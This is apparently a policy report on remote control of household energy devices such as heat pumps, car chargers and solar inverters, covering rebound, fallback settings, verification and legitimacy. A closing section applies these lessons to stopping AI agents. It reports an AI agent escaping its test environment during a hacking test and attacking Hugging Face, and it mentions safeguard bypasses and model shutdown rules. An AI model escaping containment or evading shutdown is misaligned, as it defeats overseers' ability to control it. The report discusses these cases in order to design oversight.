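A field test with home heat pumps measured how much a staged return helps. In *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018), the researchers first released all the heat pumps at noon, and the rebound peaked at 64.8 kilowatts. When they spread out the releases, it stayed below 32.6. They released each home at

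t = min(t_end + ΔT, t_start + T_max)

where t_start and t_end are the beginning and end of the event, ΔT is the longest extra wait, and T_max is the longest restriction that the home can take at the current outdoor temperature. Suppose the event runs from 10 a.m. to noon and ΔT is one hour. A draughty house with a T_max of 1.5 hours gets full power back at 11:30, one with 2.5 hours at 12:30, and a well-insulated one with 5 hours at 1 p.m.

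The formula spares the homes that cool fastest. It works best when homes differ. Identical houses would have the same T_max and return at the same time, so an operator would need to add random waits.

An aggregator that has promised a precise change in demand has its own reason to control the rebound. *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) describes simulations in which an aggregator had to keep a group of heaters within 5 percent of a promised power level. With measures against rebound, the largest error was 4.88 percent. Without them, the average and largest errors roughly doubled, and the error exceeded the limit in 1.77 percent of measurements.

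Rebound also means that a reduction mostly moves demand to another hour. *Human-in-the-Loop Simulation for Real-Time Exploration of HVAC Demand Flexibility* (2025) raised the target temperature of a simulated air-conditioned building by 1°C from noon to 2 p.m. Power use fell sharply and then briefly rose above normal. Over the day, the building used 327.55 kilowatt-hours instead of 331.19, a saving of 1.1 percent.

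A power cut produces the same effect without any command, because everything that was running tries to resume when the supply returns. In December 2025 DESNZ proposed that smart appliances should then cancel any schedule from a flexibility company, wait a random time before resuming anything, and ask the company for new instructions. A resident who switches something on by hand wouldn't have to wait, since people don't all do this in the same second. The proposal would begin as voluntary good practice, and DESNZ wants to make it compulsory from 2029.

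### Germany's 50.2-hertz problem

Until 2011, German solar inverters were preset to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. A rising frequency means there is too much supply, so disconnecting them was harmless while the grid had little solar power. But the setting stayed the same as hundreds of thousands of new systems joined the grid.

*Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys, which found that about 9 gigawatts of solar power could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day. That is three times the sudden loss for which continental Europe holds reserves. A modest surplus of power would have become a large shortage almost instantly, and the grid frequency would have fallen from slightly too high to dangerously low.

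The danger came from giving every inverter the same threshold and making each one switch off completely when it was reached. Installers had followed the rules in force at the time. The inverters would have switched off together without any fault or command.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that refitting the solar systems would cost 65 to 175 million euros, excluding network operators' and manufacturers' own costs. The plan covered around 315,000 systems, or roughly 200 to 550 euros each. A technician had to visit even though most systems needed only a software update or a changed setting.

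An ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012 required network operators to refit solar systems above 10 kilowatts so that they would disconnect in stages, according to BDEW's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012). Engineers had recommended the 10-kilowatt threshold to keep the programme cost-effective, NS Energy reported, and smaller systems kept their old setting. This compromise was reasonable because the grid can tolerate some inverters disconnecting together if the group isn't too large.

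By August 2014 network operators had refitted 200,000 systems, pv magazine (2014) reported. The work ran late because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Small practical problems added to the work. *System Stability Regulation*, the transmission companies' guidance, explains that some SMA and Schüco inverters displayed a different type name from the one on the official list, so the companies had to extend the list to help technicians find the right frequency setting.

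New inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and this has been mandatory across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire. A typical German setting removes 40 percent of output for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 hertz, 9 gigawatts of solar power would therefore fall by

9 GW × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36 gigawatts

where the old rule would have removed all 9. Even if every inverter has this same setting, the group's response grows with the size of the problem.

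Other preset rules carry similar risks. The German study found that some wind turbines and other small generators would disconnect together at 49.5 hertz, when the grid is already short of power. On 9 August 2019, a short circuit on a British overhead line caused a brief dip in voltage. Two large generating units failed to keep running through it. Many small generators also disconnected, probably because preset protection wrongly detected that their part of the network had separated from the rest. The frequency fell so far that automatic equipment cut off over one million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

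Britain has since run a programme to change those protection settings, but Bell says it is still very unclear how many small generators have which settings. He also warns that if the frequency rose to a high level, such as 52 hertz, so much generation could trip that a surplus would quickly become a shortage, as in the German case.

### When the connection fails

A device's fallback setting determines whether a lost connection mainly affects the grid or the device's owner. Suppose an aggregator has paused 100,000 car chargers during the evening peak when its server fails. If they all return to their owners' settings, demand can jump by 700 megawatts. If each falls back to 1.4 kilowatts, about the slowest rate at which a car can charge, the jump is 140 megawatts, and a car still gains 14 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. If the chargers stay off, demand doesn't jump, but drivers wake up to cars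 that haven't charged.

| Fallback setting | Whom it favours | If many devices lose contact at once |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the owner's settings | The owner | Demand or exports can jump |
| Keep to a low fixed limit | The network operator, though the owner keeps some use | The change is small and predictable |
| Stop | The network operator, if the device was overloading the local grid | Charging stops, or the grid loses solar power it may need |
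| Continue as before | Whoever gave the last command | Nothing changes at first, but the command goes out of date |

When a command expires, California's inverters return to their default settings, while South Australia's flexible connections drop to a low export limit. These fallback settings affect whether people keep their devices online. Owners can escape a restriction by unplugging the router if their device is unrestricted when offline, but if it drops to a low fixed limit, unplugging reduces how much they can export.

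Whether it is safer for a device to stop when it loses its connection depends on what the device does. Stopping solar inverters protects a crowded cable from their exports. But if thousands of them stopped after an internet failure on a winter day when the whole system was short of power, the shortage would get worse. Stopping also lets anyone who can interrupt the connection switch the devices off without forging a command.

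British chargers must still be able to charge a car when they lose contact. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) confirms that the rules require nothing more, so the manufacturer decides whether an offline charger runs at full power or slowly. DESNZ now proposes that appliances continue as they were when contact is lost, and again when it returns, which avoids a sudden rise or fall in demand. But a heat pump that a company had paused could then stay off, and the draft rules also require it to remain able to heat the home while offline. DESNZ will need to specify in the final rules when the pause ends.

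### When orders conflict

A charger can be subject to a network operator's limit of 4.2 kilowatts, an aggregator's request for 11 because power is cheap, and an owner's wish to charge at 7. For upper limits, a simple priority rule is enough:

P = min(L, R)

where L is the network operator's limit and R is the power that the owner or aggregator requests. Where the owner may overrule the aggregator, the owner's request replaces the aggregator's. If the aggregator has paused the car and the owner asks for 7 kilowatts, the car charges at 4.2 while the limit lasts and at 7 afterwards. Germany's rules give the network operator's limit priority in this way.

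The UK government's draft puts safety above every signal and user input, and lets the owner overrule flexibility services. Neither rule settles which schedule an appliance should follow when two companies, such as an electricity supplier and a heat pump manufacturer, each send one. The safety rule is also hard to apply because devices cannot detect every danger. A charger can measure an overheating plug, but a heat pump cannot detect whether someone in the home is ill and needs more warmth, so the household has to make that judgement.

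The formula also can't reconcile a limit with an order to use more power. Suppose an aggregator has promised the system operator 11 megawatts of extra demand on a sunny afternoon, from 1,000 chargers of 11 kilowatts. Network operators then limit 400 of them to 4.2 kilowatts. The group delivers

600 × 11 kW + 400 × 4.2 kW = 8.28 megawatts

and the system operator is 2.72 megawatts short. The priority rule has protected the local cables by passing the problem to the wider grid. German aggregators have to keep other devices available for such cases, but a system operator also needs to know about the limits early enough to find a replacement.

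Conflicts can also arise inside one house. If a network operator limits only the car charger, software that responds to electricity prices may charge the battery instead, so the load on the cable doesn't fall. A single limit for all the controllable devices prevents this.

### Checking whether a device obeyed

An acknowledgement proves that a device received a command, but not that its power changed. Power readings are better evidence of a change. British chargers must measure their power every second and be able to send the readings over a network. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* allow errors of up to 10 percent, as long as they aren't systematic.

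For a large group, the ban on systematic errors matters more than the 10 percent. If 10,000 chargers draw 7 kilowatts each and every reading is wrong by 0.7 kilowatts in a random direction, the errors largely cancel out. The total is typically wrong by

0.7 × √10,000 = 70 kilowatts

out of 70 megawatts. If every reading were 10 percent too low, the total would be wrong by 7 megawatts. For a payment to one household, however, 10 percent is a lot, and DESNZ wants meters accurate to 2 percent from the end of 2027. The draft rules would also make heating appliances report whether they are responding to signals from the network.

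All these readings come from the device, so faulty or manipulated firmware could report a reduction that never happened. A network operator can compare them with its own measurements at the transformer. If the operator cuts 40 chargers from 11 kilowatts to 4.2, the load should fall by 272 kilowatts. A fall of only 231 kilowatts suggests that about six chargers didn't respond. The transformer measurements can't show which six, and some of the difference may come from neighbours who turned on their ovens. Readings from each home's smart meter help identify the chargers that didn't respond.

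A limit is easier to check than a reduction. A charger limited to 4.2 kilowatts has complied if it draws no more than that, even if no car is plugged in. To pay for a reduction, a buyer has to estimate what the device would have drawn without the command. One method is to send no command to a randomly chosen group of devices and use their average draw as the estimate. If a fifth of chargers would normally be running at 7 kilowatts, the true average is 1.4 kilowatts per charger, and the average of a comparison group of 1,000 is typically within about 6 percent of that. Few streets have enough chargers for this method, but a national aggregator does.

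System operators often lack basic information about small devices. Bell recommended that NESO obtain reliable data on the type and capacity of small generators and batteries in each area, and measure or calculate in real time how much power flows between the transmission grid and each local network. One respondent to a consultation said that 2.8 percent of the power-flow meters on Britain's transmission grid send NESO readings with the wrong sign, so power flowing one way appears to flow the other. In November 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero published factsheets on its new *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), including one on an "asset visibility installer obligation". That factsheet's title suggests that installers will have to report the equipment they fit.

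## What makes a remote override legitimate

Reliable commands and accurate meters make an override work, but they don't determine who has the right to send one. The table compares the terms of the six main arrangements.

| | Germany, section 14a | California, Rule 21 | South Australia, rooftop solar | Britain, charging contracts | Colorado, AC Rewards | Manufacturers' own access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
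| Who commands | Network operator | Utility | AEMO, through grid companies and appointed agents | Company the owner signed up with | Xcel | Manufacturer |
| Trigger | Measured danger to the local network (planning data until 2028) | Emergency, unsafe conditions or maintenance | Demand too low to run the grid safely | Set by contract | Hot afternoons, emergencies | Usually none named |
| Depth | To 4.2 kW per device, higher for large heat pumps | To zero | To zero | Set by contract | A few degrees | To zero |
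| Duration | As long as the danger lasts (preventive: two hours a day) | No limit | No limit | Until the owner overrules it | Until the event ends | No limit |
| Notice | During the reduction, if the owner has a display | In writing for maintenance, none in an emergency | Market notices, sometimes afterwards | Set by contract | Message on the thermostat | Usually none |
| Payment | Lower network charges | None | None | Set by contract | $100, then $25 a year | None |
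| Right to refuse | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, except in an emergency | Only by going offline |
| Liability | Owner bears damage from lawful reductions, with exceptions | — | — | Set by contract | — | Usually in the terms of use |
| Public record | Monthly, by postcode | Explanation to the owner on request | AEMO's incident reports | — | — | None |
| End date | None (preventive: 2028) | None | None | End of contract | End of contract | None |

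*A dash marks a point that the rules and reports on a scheme leave open.*

No arrangement gives owners every protection. Germany sets the most detailed limits on overrides, but owners there can't refuse them. British drivers can always refuse, though they depend on a contract for almost every other protection. Where a public rule lets someone cut a device's power to zero, as in California and South Australia, the owner isn't paid for it. Germany's preventive control and the contracts are the only arrangements that end.

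### Whether an unused power matters

Most of these powers have done little harm so far. The South Australian shut-off of March 2021 cost each household about a dollar, and German reductions are probably still rare. On a common view that freedom is the absence of interference, owners lose no freedom until a command arrives.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a more demanding view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he describes freedom as non-domination, which means nobody is in a position to interfere in your life "more or less at will and with impunity". People with a kindly master are unfree even if the master never interferes. Pettit gives the example of the American colonists, who were unfree even if London taxed them only a penny, because the same power would let it take their last penny. Kuiper and Blume made the same kind of argument about the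 one-dollar shut-off.

Such powers are common, though. A bank can freeze an account, and a water company can close a valve. Pettit argues that a power dominates people only if it is arbitrary. If institutions force its holder to serve interests that citizens share, it restricts their choices only as natural obstacles do. A German reduction fits this description almost literally, because the cable can't carry more electricity.

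By this test, a manufacturer that has never misused its remote access still dominates its customers more than a network operator that slows their charging every evening, because the manufacturer can intervene whenever it chooses. The operator can act only when it has measured an overload, and it cannot reduce power below the guaranteed minimum. The Bundesnetzagentur rules also require it to document each reduction so that an outside expert can follow the reasoning.

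Pettit's 1997 book presents democracy as government that people can systematically contest. He considers the ability to contest decisions an essential protection, and German owners still lack it. An owner who suspects that a reduction was unnecessary can't demand the operator's measurements, because only the regulator has that right. Without them, the owner will struggle to prove that the operator broke the rules and so lost its protection from liability.

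The theory is more useful for judging how arbitrary a power is than how much is at stake. Having a car charger slowed remotely is not servitude, and a well-regulated power to override a sick person's heating may deserve more attention than an arbitrary power to override a battery.

### Consent

In all six arrangements the owner has agreed to something, whether a contract, a grid connection or a page of terms in an app. But agreement means little unless people can realistically refuse, and hardly anyone can live without a grid connection.

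The consequences of refusing remote control vary widely. Declining Xcel's programme costs a household $25 a year after the first year. A German who dislikes remote reductions can install a 3.7-kilowatt car charger, which falls below the threshold and still supplies 37 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. Owners of large, draughty houses have few options, because a heat pump below the threshold may not keep them warm. Since 2023, South Australians who turn down flexible export limits have been able to export 1.5 kilowatts per phase. Before that, people who refused to appoint an agent could not connect new solar panels to the grid.

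People also need to know what they are agreeing to and be able to change their minds. Xcel's customers had probably forgotten the clause they agreed to, and few app users read the terms. Germans with older devices can opt in to the new rules, but the Bundesnetzagentur doesn't let them return to their previous discount scheme.

Consent can justify a thermostat contract, provided the company explains before the customer signs that it may lock the thermostat in an emergency. Consent is a weak justification for compulsory schemes. They can still be legitimate, as speed limits are without each driver's consent, but they need another justification.

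### Harm to people on the same cable

An overloaded transformer can leave a whole street without power, including homes that have no heat pump or car charger. Preventing that is a good reason to restrict someone's devices, even if they never agreed to the restriction.

But no single charger causes the overload. In the German example of 40 cars on one transformer, demand is 190 kilowatts too high, and unplugging any one car still leaves it 179 kilowatts too high. Each car's owner can fairly say that the network company contributed more to the problem because it chose the transformer.

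When a transformer is overloaded, it is reasonable to ask every car owner to give up a similar share of charging power, even though no single car causes the overload. Emission limits likewise apply to every car, although one car's exhaust doesn't make a city's air unhealthy. The case for sharing the burden this way weakens if the overload continues for years. In the first winter, the operator may have had no chance to install a bigger transformer, but by the fifth, its own decisions contribute more to the overload than any one car does.

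This justification also limits what an override may be used for. It covers slowing chargers to protect a transformer, but not because power is expensive that evening. It certainly doesn't cover stopping an inverter over a distributor's sales agreement, as some Deye owners believed had happened to them.

The power exchange EPEX SPOT thought even the German rules went too far. Its *Konsultationsbeitrag* (2023), submitted to the consultation on them, argued that compulsory control should be clearly limited, for example to defined emergencies, because it draws out less flexibility than a market could. EPEX SPOT runs such a market, so it has an interest in the answer.

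Its argument works better for a region than for a street. If only ten households can reduce the load on an overloaded transformer, they can demand almost any price once the operator needs them. They could also plan to charge at 6 p.m. just to be paid not to. A compulsory reduction with a fixed payment avoids both problems.

### Fair exchange

The German payment is smaller than it looks. Fabianek, Liepold and Madlener (2025), in *A multi-criteria assessment framework for direct load control in residential buildings*, put the average at 140 euros a year. The consumer federation's response to the draft rules, vzbv's *Regelungen und Netzentgelte für steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen angemessen ausgestalten* (2023), gives the formula for the flat discount:

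discount = 50 + 30 + 3,750 × c × 0.2

where c is the local network charge in euros per kilowatt-hour and 3,750 is the yearly consumption that the regulator assumed for a typical device. At 8 cents, the discount comes to 140 euros. The first 80 euros only cover the extra cost of the smart meter and control box, so the owner gets 60 euros a year, or 5 a month, for accepting the reductions.

The owner also gets a prompt connection. This matters because operators had begun to delay approvals, and a right to connect is little use to someone who has to wait years for it. Arguably, though, network companies ought to connect people anyway, so owners are giving something up to get what they were already due. The Bundesnetzagentur rules lend this objection some support, because even an owner who has paid the operator a contribution towards grid capacity must take part.

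The draft rules were harsher on owners. They included a penalty of 500 euros for failing to reduce power when they could, and 5,000 euros for failing to report that they had permanently taken a device out of service. vzbv wanted the larger penalty at least halved, because the most anyone could gain by cheating was a few hundred euros. The final rules contain neither penalty.

In South Australia there is no exchange. The Smart Energy Council's 2021 submission *Access, pricing and incentive arrangements for distributed energy resources (retail)*, which includes Kuiper and Blume's paper, cites research by the consultancy CutlerMerz on public acceptance of controlling household devices. The research found that compulsory schemes which protect the system but do little for the owner need the most effort to win acceptance. Its recommendations include compensating owners for private costs and checking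 whether a voluntary scheme would be enough.

Even a dollar of compensation would make whoever orders a shut-off count its cost. The German discount doesn't do this, because it stays the same however often the operator reduces power. A payment for each hour of reduction would give the operator a reason to limit reductions and to build more grid capacity.

Payment can't justify every override. If it could, a wealthy company could buy the right to switch off anything. Payment can make a justified override fairer by ensuring that people who lose power for others' benefit don't also lose money.

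### Who made the rule

Germany's parliament authorized the regulator to make the rules for section 14a. South Australia's government made its own regulations, and California's utilities write a tariff that their regulator approves. Xcel's authority to override devices comes from a contract, and a manufacturer's usually comes from terms it wrote itself.

A vote in parliament gives an override more legitimacy than a clause in an app does, but legislators rarely decide the details that matter to owners. In Germany, three unelected officials, a chair and two assessors, set the discount in a decision by the Bundesnetzagentur (2023).

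A regulator can still be more answerable on details than a parliament. The German officials published drafts, gave reasons and raised the guaranteed minimum after respondents explained what chargers needed. vzbv welcomed that change and the two-hour limit on preventive control. South Australia allowed less than two weeks for comments and bypassed the national rule-making body, where, according to the Smart Energy Council submission, interested parties could have argued about what served consumers best. Both governments had legal authority, but only the German process gave critics much chance to change the outcome.

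Majorities can also be unfair to minorities. Most households in Australia and Germany don't have rooftop solar, so most voters never bear the burden of a shut-off. Democratic authority therefore needs limits that protect the people who do.

### Who declares the emergency

Three of the six arrangements give the commanding party more power in an emergency, and that party also largely decides whether an emergency exists. Xcel declared the emergency that let it lock its customers' thermostats. Under Rule 21, the utility is first to judge whether there is an emergency. In South Australia, AEMO decides when demand is too low.

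Political theorists have long worried about this arrangement in governments. A commentary from the Mises Institute, an American free-market think tank, cites Friedrich Hayek's view that those who declare an emergency need not be the ones who gain power from it. It adds that one person can usually declare an emergency, but a legislature has to organize a vote to end it.

The party that declares an emergency can be biased even if it doesn't profit from it. Xcel and the Californian utilities are private companies, and an override may save them from buying expensive power or explaining a blackout. AEMO earns nothing by shutting off solar panels, but people will blame it if the grid collapses, and few will notice if 12,500 households lose a dollar each. An organization in that position will tend to act too early rather than too late.

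In Australia, one body sets the guidelines for using paid reserves and another acts on them. When power is short, the market operator, AEMO, uses the reserves under guidelines from an independent Reliability Panel. For minimum demand, however, AEMO defined the problem, set the technical requirements and prescribed the remedy, as the Smart Energy Council points out in its submission. AEMO's 2020 report relied on the phrase "extreme abnormal conditions" without defining it. AEMO has since introduced three levels of public warning, which helps, but it still issues the warnings itself.

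An independent panel can set the trigger for an override in advance and leave the operator to check whether measurements have reached it. The panel can't meet every time demand falls, because the fall may take only minutes. Germany comes close to this arrangement, because its regulator decides how much measured data an operator needs before it can claim an overload.

### How a last resort becomes routine

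Bjornskov and Voigt studied national constitutions and found that countries are very unlikely to remove emergency provisions once they have had them. In *Emergency Europe*, White describes how the language of emergency in the European Union can shield decisions with lasting consequences from public debate. A rule about solar inverters is a much smaller matter than a suspended constitution, but either could become permanent or go undebated.

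In 2021, critics of South Australia's remote shut-off powers had reason to expect those powers to grow. On 17 March, three days after the first shut-off, the state's energy department held consultation sessions on making pool pumps, car chargers, water heaters and air conditioners controllable. The Smart Energy Council also objected to a proposed national contract clause that would have let network companies curtail exports during planned interruptions as well as unplanned ones, even without an emergency.

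The record since then is better than the critics feared. Grid companies seem to have used the emergency power on only eight days. Flexible export limits became routine instead. Households choose these limits and can keep using their own solar power under them, which is a fairer way to deal with a frequent problem than declaring an emergency each time it occurs.

An end date would have improved the South Australian rules, even though the danger lasted. AEMO advised in 2020 that a second transmission link would largely remove one of the main risks after 2023. If the rules had expired then, the government would have had to show owners why it still needed them, and AEMO could have presented evidence that the possible shut-offs had grown. The override power would probably have been renewed.

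Germany's preventive control has a national end date and a separate deadline in each network area, counted from when the operator first uses it. The local deadline is better designed, because an operator that starts early must also have its measuring equipment in place early. A government can extend any deadline, but it has to do so publicly.

Published logs work only if people can learn something from them. The German list gives monthly totals by postcode, so a journalist could find the areas where operators reduce power for the most hours. The list would be far more useful if it also showed the measured load, because outsiders can't currently tell whether a reduction was larger than necessary. Manufacturers publish no comparable record, even though each command already passes through their servers.

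### What people say they would accept

*Taking Charge* (Fell, 2016) describes an experiment, first published in 2015, in which Fell and his colleagues showed each of 2,002 British bill-payers one of five electricity tariffs. Four had prices that varied over the day, and two of those came with automatic heating control. Under the fifth, the supplier could switch electric heating off and on at busy times, but the temperature would change by less than 1°C and the household could overrule the supplier as often as it liked.

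The remote-control tariff was the most popular of the five tariffs. Of the people who saw it, 37 percent said they would sign up and 30 percent said they wouldn't. For the other four, between 25 and 30 percent said they would sign up and between 33 and 43 percent said they wouldn't. People also thought the remote-control tariff would be the easiest to use.

The offer was unusually generous. It cut the price of power from 14 to 12 pence per unit, which would have saved about £107 on the average household gas bill of £752. Fell cites an estimate that controlling a heat pump this way might be worth only £10 to £15 a year. Most participants had gas heating and had to imagine an electric system. The experiment shows that people don't reject remote control on principle, but it doesn't show that they would accept it on ordinary terms.

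Ten years later, British attitudes looked less favourable. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) surveyed 3,416 people for the organization that promotes smart meters, and 64 percent approved of home energy automation in general. But when asked which appliances they would be comfortable automating, only 6 percent of electric car owners chose car charging and 5 percent of heat pump owners chose the heat pump.

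The survey didn't mention that people could overrule the automation, which BIT acknowledges may have made them more worried about losing control. Drivers in the Alberta experiment, who knew they could refuse, hardly ever did. The two groups aren't comparable in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people dislike the idea of automated charging more than the experience.

Americans also prefer to control their own use. According to SECC's *Consumer Understanding of Demand Response* (2026), 66 percent would join a programme in which they reduce their use themselves, and 53 percent one in which the provider reduces it for them. Only 6 to 7 percent were enrolled, so stated willingness is a poor predictor of enrolment. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites earlier research in which up to 30 percent of participating households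 overrode their thermostats during an event, even though they can lose the reward for doing so.

Choice experiments, in which people pick between packages of terms, give a better idea of which terms matter. Liepold and Madlener surveyed 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for *What Will You Accept?* (2025). Payment influenced their choices most, followed by the length and frequency of interventions. People demanded less money if they kept some control, so a right to refuse can make a scheme cheaper, as long as people don't use it too often.

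Germany's section 14a does well on payment because it offers a discount, but badly on duration and frequency because it limits neither for ordinary reductions. Its supporters can cite Fabianek and colleagues, who questioned 34 households in a German pilot project and found that frequency and duration came last of five criteria, after payment, comfort, control and transparency. But this was a small group of volunteers, nearly 80 percent of them men and many with jobs in technology or energy. They had also lived with a control box for over a year, so they may have learned that interventions caused them little trouble.

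The size of the guaranteed minimum also affects acceptance. *Survey evidence on cost-effective residential flexibility contracts* (Rigaux, Hamels and Ovaere, 2025) covers around 3,000 households, about 70 percent of which were willing to take part. Drivers hardly cared about losing range if they had more than 100 kilometres left. Below that, they valued each kilometre at up to 40 cents. They valued a one-degree drop in room temperature at about 2 euros.

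A driver who comes home with an empty battery and has to leave again in two hours gains about 40 kilometres of range at Germany's minimum of 4.2 kilowatts. That is 60 kilometres short of the 100 at which drivers stop worrying. At 40 cents per kilometre, the shortfall is worth 24 euros, almost five months of the German payment. For a car parked overnight, the loss is close to zero. A minimum that depends on when the driver has to leave would match people's needs better than a fixed one, but the operator would have to know or trust the driver's plans.

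Users TCP (2026), an international research programme on energy users, concludes in its guidebook for trials that bill guarantees and trial periods encourage people to join more effectively than one-off bonuses. It also recommends automation that people consent to and can overrule.

None of this makes an override legitimate by itself, because people can be happy with terms they don't understand. Only 48 percent of BIT survey respondents had heard of "demand flexibility". But if most people would reject a scheme once they knew its terms, a statute can't fix that problem.

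### Who bears the burden

Tenants often live with an override that someone else accepted. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to heat pumps in Germany, surveyed only owners because tenants generally can't choose their heating. Tenants also have no say in whether a landlord with a central heat pump chooses direct control or an energy management system, though the choice affects how warm their flats stay when power is reduced. Whether they get any of the discount depends on how the landlord bills them.

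People who are ill may need steady warmth or cooling. Germany exempts police chargers and the cooling of operating theatres, but not the home of someone with a serious illness. BIT found no notable difference between vulnerable people and others in willingness to use power flexibly, but an average for such a broad group is weak evidence about the few who could be harmed.

An exemption for them would cost their neighbours very little. In the example of 40 cars sharing 250 kilowatts, each gets 6.25. If one keeps its full 11 kilowatts, the other 39 get

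(250 − 11) / 39 = 6.13 kilowatts

or 2 percent less. The difficulty is that people would have to prove their illness to a network company. A doctor's certificate that states only that the household qualifies would limit how much they have to reveal.

Households without flexible devices help pay for the discounts through their own network charges. vzbv expected this to be barely noticeable at first but to grow with the number of heat pumps and electric cars, so it wanted to cap the discount at 100 euros. If five million devices earned 140 euros each, the discounts would total 700 million euros a year. Split among Germany's roughly 41 million households, that would be about 17 euros each if they paid for all of it. Households without the devices also benefit, because controllable devices use the existing network more fully and may postpone new cables. The regulator couldn't yet measure this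 benefit, so the factor of 0.2 in the formula is an assumption.

The alternative discount, 60 percent off the network charge, favours people who use a lot of power. If the charge is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a heat pump that uses 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves 384 euros and one that uses 3,000 saves 144, though the operator may limit both equally. vzbv found this hard to justify when operators should rarely limit devices, and wanted to drop the discount.

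In Australia, the complaint is that all consumers pay for the reserves that protect the grid from shortages, but only solar owners bear the cost of dealing with a surplus. Their panels cause much of that surplus, which is a fair reason for them to bear some of the cost, but everyone benefits when the grid stays on.

People who connect late can be worst off. German chargers installed before 2024 without a discount never have to slow down, although they load the cable as much as new ones. Suppose 10 of the 40 cars use these older chargers. They take 110 of the 250 kilowatts, and the other 30 cars share the remaining 140, or 4.7 each instead of 6.25. If 20 of the chargers are old, they take 220 kilowatts. The operator can't cut the 20 new ones below 4.2 each, or 84 in total, so the transformer is still overloaded by 54 kilowatts.

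The regulator had reason to exempt older devices, since their owners bought them under different rules and many of the devices would need new control equipment. But early buyers of electric cars were probably richer on average than people who buy one second-hand in 2028, so the exemption is likely to shift the burden unfairly towards people with less money until the old chargers wear out.

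## Lessons for stopping and limiting autonomous software agents

AI agents, or software agents, are AI systems that take actions for a user with little supervision, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. Thousands of agents that each check a ticket website every two seconds can overload the site even though one can't, and the same is true of car chargers on a transformer. Like chargers, agents serve many different owners, run unattended and share infrastructure that wasn't built to serve them all at once. Many also use the same few AI models, so they may react identically to the same event, as Germany's solar inverters were set to do at 50.2 hertz.

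Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that good behaviour by each AI agent isn't enough. They compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, and point out that roads also need traffic lights and speed limits. They propose shared technical systems, outside the agents, that shape what agents can do. They draw comparisons with road traffic and the internet. Extending the idea to the electricity grid is this report's inference, as are the equivalents suggested below where no source is named.

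### Who can stop an AI agent today

A typical AI agent depends on several companies. One offers it to customers, a second provides the model, and a third may rent out the servers. The agent also uses other companies' websites and payment systems.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| User | End the task, change passwords, block the payment card | May not be watching |
| Company offering the AI agent | Suspend a task or account, withdraw access to tools | Controls only its own product |
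| Model provider | Close an account, withdraw a model | Can't reach a copy on someone else's hardware |
| Hosting company | Shut down the server | Rarely knows what the software is doing |
| Website or service the AI agent uses | Refuse its requests | The AI agent can go elsewhere |
| State | Order any of the others to act | Needs legal authority and someone able to comply |

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes how these powers can fall short. In its scenario, an AI agent that recommends films and products on many platforms malfunctions, posting spam and overloading services. A service can cancel the agent's access key and block its internet address, but the agent can still move to services it hasn't used before. The service could also warn the user, but someone with many agents running in the background may not notice.

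In a more serious, real case in July 2026, an AI agent broke out of its test environment during an OpenAI test of hacking ability and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. By contrast, a network operator with an overloaded transformer at least knows which houses it supplies.

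An order aimed at some users can affect everyone if the people carrying it out can't tell users apart. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls, a power meant for something else, on Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, as Roll Call reports, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Queensland's solar shut-off has a similar weakness, because its signal disconnects every participating system on a substation.

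### What existing rules and codes ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because stopping software halfway through a series of payments may do more damage than letting it finish. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

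The article covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so it usually doesn't apply to an ordinary shopping assistant. It also gives a stop button to the organization that uses the AI system, but not to a booking site swamped by other people's AI agents.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to the magazine THE Journal, the draft requires a model itself to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a rule resembles a preset in an inverter, but a technician can read the inverter's setting, while training only makes a model more likely to behave as intended.

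Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to conclude it as the "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: openness about risks, independent checks, keeping AI out of the hands of people who would misuse it, and ensuring that people can tell when AI "is going wrong and step in". The announcement leaves open who may step in, on what evidence and how far. Most of Germany's rules on heat pumps and chargers deal with these questions.

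Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This strengthens the case for controls that work from outside the model.

### American bills to stop dangerous models

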